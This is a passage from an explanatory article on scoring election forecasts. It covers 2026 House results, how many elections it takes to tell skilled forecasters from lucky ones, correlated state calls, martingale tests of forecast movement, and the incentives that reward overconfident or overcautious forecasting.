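That fits the earlier evidence that averaging cancels individual mistakes. It is less clear that the crowd had more knowledge than was built into the model. The readers chose to take part, and 31 of the 54 outscored the site's forecast individually, so the average combined many strong entries.

### Many races, one national swing

A presidential election also consists of many contests, but only a few are competitive, and pollsters survey those heavily. By Election Day, the polls largely determine the forecast. Polls are scarce in House races, so the final forecasts there still depend heavily on the fundamentals. House results therefore test assumptions that barely affect the final presidential forecast.

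House results are particularly useful for checking how a model ranks districts. If a model overestimates the value of incumbency, for example, incumbents will do worse than predicted in many districts. A forecaster can also check whether the errors across hundreds of districts are about as large as the model predicted.

But a midterm has only one national swing. Suppose a model forecasts that a Democrat will fall 2 points of vote share short of winning a district. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 4 points, the Democrat has a 31% chance. National uncertainty contributes a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and local uncertainty contributes 3.7. If a national swing then lifts Democrats 2.3 points above the forecast, candidates with this forecast will win about 53% of their races. The model will look badly calibrated even if its assumptions about both kinds of uncertainty were right.

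In a fairer test, the forecaster first checks how unusual the national miss was, which gives one observation, then subtracts that miss from each district's error and looks at what remains. By the rough calculation above, FiftyPlusOne did worse on the first part than on the second.

The House total allows a simple check of the second part. FiftyPlusOne's median forecast was about 240 seats. If a 4-point lead wins 218 seats and an 8.8-point lead wins 240, each extra point is worth about 4.6 seats. At that rate, a 13.5-point lead would produce about 262 seats, close to the 255 to 260 that Democrats were on course to win. Most of the model's seat error therefore came from underestimating the national vote, and it converted votes into seats well.

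Morris argues that the fundamentals were a very good guide to the 2026 result, but the published scores measure only whole forecasts. Finding out whether the fundamentals improved the forecast would require scoring the same model with and without them on the same seats.

### Patterns across the years

Poll-based forecasts tend to err in the same direction. In each presidential election from 2008 to 2020, every such forecast in the first table overestimated the same party. In 2024, nearly all the forecasts behind PollyVote's average were too favourable to Harris. In 2026, the polling average and FiftyPlusOne's seat forecasts for both chambers were too favourable to Republicans.

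The direction of the polling error is much harder to predict. Polls overstated Democrats in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections, were close to the results in the 2018 and 2022 midterms, and overstated Republicans by more than 2 points in 2026. Subtracting the 2024 error from the 2026 polls would have made them about a point less accurate. Subtracting the previous election's error has helped in only two of the six elections since 2016.

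FiveThirtyEight's errors from 2008 to 2020 show how easily a short record can suggest a pattern. In a study of 2008, Rothschild criticised the site for underestimating incumbents, and it underestimated the president's party in three of the four elections (2008, 2012 and 2020). It also overestimated Democrats in three of the four (2008, 2016 and 2020). The 2026 polls fit neither pattern, since they overestimated Republicans, who held the presidency.

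The fundamentals have a longer streak, since their average overestimated Republicans in every presidential election from 1992 to 2020 except 2000. But in 2024, Abramowitz's equation and the state approval and economy model both overestimated Harris. The fundamentals' average has been nearly perfect only once, in 2020. The only evidence so far that markets overtake models in the last days of a midterm campaign is from 2026.

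Rankings of forecasters have been unstable because the boldest forecaster gets the best score when the favourite wins and the worst when the favourite loses. Wang's score went from the best of those listed in 2012 to the worst in 2016, while FiveThirtyEight's went from worst to best. In 2026, FiftyPlusOne's 98% forecast had the best score in the House table, although the same polling error in the other direction would have put the majority in doubt.

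## How many elections it takes to tell good forecasters from lucky ones

With rankings this unstable, one or two elections can't show who is good at forecasting. Grimmer and colleagues calculated how many it would take. They favoured the forecasters by assuming that a forecaster's skill never changes and that each election is independent of the one before.

Grimmer and colleagues first compared a forecaster with a pundit who picks winners by tossing a coin. Suppose the forecaster is right 75% of the time, as FiveThirtyEight was from 2008 to 2020. After one election, the chance that the forecaster is right and the pundit wrong is 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5%. The chance of the reverse is 12.5%, and the chance of a tie is 50%. They extended the calculation over more elections until the forecaster had at least a 95% chance of having called more winners than the pundit.

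| How often the forecaster is right | Elections needed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6 | 24 |
| 85% | 12 | 48 |
| 75% | 24 | 96 |
| 65% | 65 | 260 |
| 55% | 559 | 2,236 |

After five elections, the 75% forecaster has only a 70% chance of being ahead of the coin-flipper.

A 95% chance is a strict requirement, and the 75% forecaster would need only nine elections for an 80% chance. But counting a lead of one correct call as success is very lenient. If two pundits both toss coins for 24 elections, each has a 44% chance of finishing ahead of the other, so a lead alone is weak evidence of skill.

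### Comparing stated probabilities

Grimmer and colleagues then compared forecasters who give probabilities. They assumed that the favourite's true chance of winning each election is 89%, the figure FiveThirtyEight gave Joe Biden in 2020. A perfectly calibrated forecaster, who always says 89%, needs seven elections to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than someone who always says 50%. The same forecaster needs 25 elections against a rival who always says 70%, and 647 elections, or 2,588 years, against one who always says 85%.

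The wait is so long because one upset wipes out the lead the better forecaster gains from almost seven wins by the favourite. The 89% forecaster gains 0.010 on the 85% forecaster each time the favourite wins, but falls back by 0.070 when the favourite loses. The better forecaster is ahead only if favourites have won more than 87% of the time, so the record has to be long enough to distinguish a true rate of 89% from 87%.

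The 2,588 years apply only to the Brier score, and Grimmer and colleagues are mistaken in saying that average absolute error gives the same waiting times. Whenever favourites win more than half the time, the more extreme forecast has the lower absolute error on average. By that measure, the 89% forecaster would reach a 95% chance of leading after three elections, but someone who always said 100% would do even better.

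### Rival models in a simulated world

Real forecasters also predict state results, so Grimmer and colleagues assumed that FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model was exactly right. They drew 1,000 elections, or 4,000 years' worth, from its simulated maps and scored it against four alternatives: *The Economist*'s 2020 forecast, prices from the betting site PredictIt, a forecast called The Cycle, and FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast. The polls and conditions were the same in every election, and each forecaster repeated its own forecast each time.

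| Rival forecast | State Brier score | State winners called | Absolute error in electoral votes | Squared error in electoral votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight 2016 | 14 elections | 27 | 39 | 29 |
| The Cycle | 17 | 55 | 653 | 529 |
| *The Economist* | 21 | 317 | more than 1,000 | 302 |
| PredictIt | 22 | 23 | 44 | 33 |

It takes 56 years of elections to show reliably that even FiveThirtyEight's out-of-date forecast is less accurate. For *The Economist*'s forecast, it takes 84 years using state Brier scores, but more than 4,000 using absolute error in electoral votes. Two models can give different odds in many states and still predict similar national totals, so that their national errors are almost the same in every election.

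The simulation assumed that FiveThirtyEight's model was better than its rivals, so these results can't be evidence that it was. The state columns may also be too optimistic, because Gelman found implausibly low correlations between some states in the model. If real states move together more than the simulated ones, each real election provides less information than a simulated one.

### Why 51 state results add so little

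A forecaster who is right about Michigan is more likely to be right about Wisconsin as well, since the polls may have erred in both. Suppose a forecaster predicts *N* states in each of *T* elections, σ² is the variance of a single call (coded 1 if right and 0 if wrong), and the calls for any two states in the same year have a correlation of ρ. Then

variance of measured accuracy = σ²(1 − ρ)/(*NT*) + σ²ρ/*T*

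Adding more states shrinks the first term but does nothing to the second, which falls only with more elections. To see what the states are worth, one can ask how many independent results would give the same variance:

effective number of results per election = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

With 51 results and a correlation of 0.3, that is 51/16, or about 3.2.

| Correlation between calls | What 51 state results are worth | What 3,000 county results are worth |
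|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 3,000 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Counties hardly help, and the last column is generous to them, because neighbouring counties usually have more in common than states do.

Suppose a forecaster has called 90% of states correctly over five elections. The standard error of that figure would be 1.9 points if the calls were independent, but 7.5 points if they had a correlation of 0.3. Comparing two forecasters on the same states is somewhat easier, because an upset that both miss doesn't change the difference between their scores.

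For two toss-up states, a correlation of only about 0.45 in vote share is enough to produce a correlation of 0.3 between calls. The formula also treats every state as equally hard to call, but any serious forecaster gets Wyoming right, so the useful evidence comes from a handful of close states. Those states differ in electoral votes, so a forecaster can call more states correctly than a rival and still do worse at predicting who becomes president.

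### Scoring the vote instead of the winner

Gelman accepted much of this in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, but thought the comparison with coin-flipping went too far. Forecasters predict vote shares, and a test that records only who won discards most of that information. A model that predicted about 60% of the two-party vote for Ronald Reagan in 1984 was much more informative than a correct coin flip. Gelman noted that fundamentals models also favoured the winner in 1988, 1992 and 1996. Coin-flipping seems to perform well mainly because most elections since 2000 have been close.

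A rough calculation shows how many fewer elections are needed when forecasters are scored on vote share instead of on winners. Suppose election results vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and two forecasters make independent errors in vote share with standard deviations of 2 and 3 points. The better one calls about 85% of winners and the other about 80%. It takes around 220 elections for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of leading in winners called, but only 18 to have the same chance of leading when they are compared by squared error in vote share.

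But 18 elections take 72 years, and that example assumes a large gap between the forecasters, 2 versus 3 points. If the standard deviations were 2.0 and 2.2 points, telling the forecasters apart by comparing vote shares would take about 300 elections. This supports Gelman's other conclusion, that nobody can rank reasonable forecasts by their accuracy.

For example, around the start of September 2020, *The Economist* gave Biden an 87% chance of winning and FiveThirtyEight gave him 71%. According to Gelman and colleagues, *The Economist*'s odds were based on a forecast that he would get about 54% of the vote, give or take 2 points, and FiveThirtyEight's on about 53%, give or take 3. Biden got 52.3%. If both forecasts were normal curves, that result was only 7% more likely under *The Economist*'s forecast than under FiveThirtyEight's, so it barely helps to choose between them.

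Bad models are much easier to identify. Donald Trump's 2016 victory was 29 times as likely under a forecast that gave Hillary Clinton a 71% chance as under one that gave her 99%. If the two forecasters kept giving favourites those same chances, the favourites would have to win about ten elections to offset that result. One election can therefore be strong evidence against a very confident forecast, but it provides little evidence about which of two cautious forecasts is better.

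Comparing a model's forecasts with state vote shares can reveal faults that don't show up in wins and losses. In October 2020, a reader of Gelman's blog noticed that *The Economist*'s model, when fitted to past elections, gave some actual state results a probability of only 0.001. In *More on martingale property of probabilistic forecasts* (2020), Gelman agreed that the model's tails were probably too narrow. He admitted that his team had concentrated on who won and had not made full use of the vote shares.

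Grimmer and colleagues, not fully persuaded, replied that if Steven Rosenstone's model calls 85% of winners and he began forecasting in 1980, it would take until 2028 to distinguish him from a coin-flipper. A pundit who recognised the obvious landslides would be even harder to beat. But this calculation again scores forecasts by whether they pick the winner, which Gelman had objected to.

G. Elliott Morris, then at 538, proposed comparing forecasters with a pundit who expects each state to vote as it did last time, with some uncertainty. This is a better benchmark than a coin flip, because beating a coin flip in safe states like Wyoming and Connecticut doesn't show skill. It is also harder to beat, because past results already predict most states.

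The economist Rajiv Sethi suggested scoring models by the money they would make. *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (2021) applies this idea to *The Economist*'s 2020 model, using a bot that traded on its state forecasts throughout the campaign. Sethi expects that a coin-flipper would lose heavily in such a test. Daily trading provides many more observations than election results do, but a bot can profit even if the model is wrong, because other traders read the same forecasts and move prices toward them.

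### Borrowing evidence from congressional races

The Princeton Election Consortium's *A Presidential/downticket prediction challenge* proposed testing forecasters on states and Senate races together, by checking their calibration and whether their typical error is about as large as their stated uncertainty. It criticized FiveThirtyEight for habitually overstating its uncertainty.

Calibration tests need many independent events. If ten independent favourites each have a 70% chance of winning, the share that wins has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so anything from five to nine wins is compatible with good calibration. FiveThirtyEight once published a calibration chart based on hundreds of thousands of forecasts, but most were forecasts of the same races on different days, and the races came from only a few election years.

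Congressional elections help mainly because they happen every two years, which doubles the number of national swings. A single midterm has about 470 House and Senate races, but if the correlation between calls is just 0.1, they provide about as much information as ten independent results.

Grimmer and colleagues doubt that success in these races carries over to presidential ones. Whether it does depends on which part of the model the races test. The 2026 races provide good evidence of how well a forecaster converts a national swing into seats, but a presidential forecast hardly needs that skill. Forecasts of both kinds of election must allow for a shared polling error, so a forecaster who repeatedly misjudges that allowance in midterms deserves less trust in presidential years. The right allowance may still differ between the two, because polls of presidential races have had smaller biases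 than polls of Senate races.

### A check that needs no result

Faults can also show up in how a forecast changes before the election. A sound forecast is a martingale, so nobody should be able to predict which way it will move next. *On the ethics of pollsters or journalists or political scientists betting* (2023) points out that forecasters who use a plain polling average as their prediction fail this test, because some movements in the polls are predictable, such as the shrinking of Michael Dukakis's summer lead in 1988.

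In *Election Predictions as Martingales*, Taleb (2017) argued that many 2016 forecasts failed too. He treated a forecast probability like the price of a prediction-market contract. If the probability predictably falls from 80% to 60%, a trader can profit by selling the contract at 80 cents and buying it back at 60. Taleb reasoned that when the outcome is very uncertain, the price should stay near 50 cents and move little, whatever the polls do. He objected to forecasts that fell from 48% to 15% while the forecasters stressed how uncertain the race was.

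*Election predictions are arbitrage-free* (Clayton, 2019) showed that part of this argument is wrong. Greater volatility pulls the odds toward 50% for any given polling lead, but it also produces larger leads, and the two effects cancel. In an even race where opinion follows a random walk, a perfectly coherent forecast is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100% at the halfway point, whatever the size of the daily steps. FiveThirtyEight's 2016 odds for Clinton ranged from 55% to 85% over the last five months, which is not in itself an error.

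Taleb's complaint does apply to forecasters who underestimate how far opinion will move. If opinion in Clayton's example moves twice as far as the forecaster assumes, the forecast at the halfway point has a 41% chance of being above 95% or below 5%, compared with 10% if the assumption is right.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the idea into a test. They measure movement by squaring each change in the probability and adding up the squares, including the final jump to 0 or 1. If the forecast starts at *p* and the forecaster updates correctly, then

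expected total movement = *p*(1 − *p*)

This is because the expected squared change in a forecast probability *p* equals the expected fall in *p*(1 − *p*), a measure of uncertainty that reaches zero once the result is known. A forecaster may change their mind a lot, but on average their uncertainty must fall by a corresponding amount.

Their example is a forecast that two coin tosses will both be heads, which starts at 25%.

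| Tosses | Forecast after each step | Total movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25%, 50%, 100% | 0.25² + 0.50² = 0.3125 |
| Heads, tails | 25%, 50%, 0% | 0.25² + 0.50² = 0.3125 |
| Tails, heads | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.25² = 0.0625 |
| Tails, tails | 25%, 0%, 0% | 0.25² = 0.0625 |

The four sequences are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals 0.25 × 0.75. In *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, Foster and Stine (2021) derive the same total and use it to check forecasts of basketball games. In their experience, too much movement has been more common than too little.

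Readers of Gelman's blog disagreed about whether anyone can apply such a test to a single campaign. One objected that a forecast can be a martingale under the forecaster's own model, whatever sequence of numbers it produces. This objection doesn't apply to Augenblick and Rabin's limits, because they hold for every model that updates correctly. For a forecast that starts at 50%, the average movement is 0.25, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that total movement above about 2.07 has less than a 5% chance. Their numerical work suggests that the true limit is nearer 1.31.

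Few campaigns will come close to either figure. Even if FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast for Clinton had swung between 55% and 85% at every monthly check, five swings would have added only 0.45. The drop from 71% to zero when she lost added 0.50, for a total of 0.95. Gradual changes add even less in a daily check. A 30-point rise adds 0.09 in one jump, but only 0.003 in 30 equal steps. The test is much stronger with many forecasts. Augenblick and Rabin found 20% too much movement on average across nearly 300 geopolitical questions and more than 3,000 forecasters. State forecasts from one campaign can't easily provide as much evidence, because the same national polls move them all.

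A useless forecast can also pass this check. Someone who says 50% every day until the result arrives has a total movement of exactly 0.25, which matches the formula. The check can reveal incoherent updating, but passing it doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything.

Sometimes a model's flaws can be found without any data. Gelman and colleagues acknowledged that *The Economist*'s 2020 model was not a true martingale, because it used the latest economic figures without allowing for how they might change by November. They expected that a corrected version would have been less confident of a Biden victory in the early months.

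### What slow feedback rewards

Honesty improves a forecaster's Brier score on average, but readers see only a few elections and tend to remember which forecaster came first. Suppose favourites really have a 70% chance of winning. The table shows how often a forecaster who always exaggerates or understates that chance would get a better Brier score than one who reports 70%.

| Chance stated each time | Ahead after 1 election | After 5 elections | After 25 elections |
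|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 47% | 32% |
| 80% | 70% | 53% | 34% |
| 100% | 70% | 17% | 3% |

Most forecasters who claim certainty are proved wrong within five elections. But a forecaster who believes 70% and says 80% is more likely than not to have a better score after 20 years than one who honestly says 70%, and still has a one-in-three chance of this after a century. Scores penalize moderate dishonesty too slowly to discourage it, so other incentives matter more.

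Some incentives favour confidence. Gelman and colleagues compare forecasters to car mechanics, who lose customers if they admit they don't know what is wrong. Forecasters can survive even spectacular failures. *The New York Times* still published Sam Wang's explanation of the polls after his 2016 forecast failed. When forecasters compete for attention, a bold forecast that turns out to be right may bring much more praise than a cautious one.

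Other incentives favour caution, especially for established forecasters whose names are attached to the odds. After his 1992 model, Gelman stayed out of regular forecasting partly because one unlucky election could have made him look foolish. A forecaster can also make a record look better by publishing 50% intervals that are wide enough to contain 70% of results. In FiveThirtyEight's calibration chart, political events given a 20% chance happened 14% of the time, and those given 80% happened 88% of the time. That fits Nate Silver's stated preference for conservative forecasts, but the evidence is weak because it comes from only a few election years. The site's sports forecasts, which can be checked against results far more often, appeared well calibrated.

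Forecasters can also be too cautious. After the 2024 election, Gelman defended near-even odds in *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) against the charge that forecasters had given up. A reader of his blog had suggested that 60% is the ideal number to publish, because the forecaster can claim success if the favourite wins and call the race a coin toss otherwise. Gelman agreed that it was a "sweet spot".

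News organisations also want something new to report each day, but a good forecast seldom changes much. Small changes in win probability give them something to report at little risk to the forecaster. *A 10% swing in win probability corresponds approximately to a 0.4% swing* notes that in a close race, even a 10-point change in win probability can reflect a shift in the vote too small for any poll or polling average to detect.
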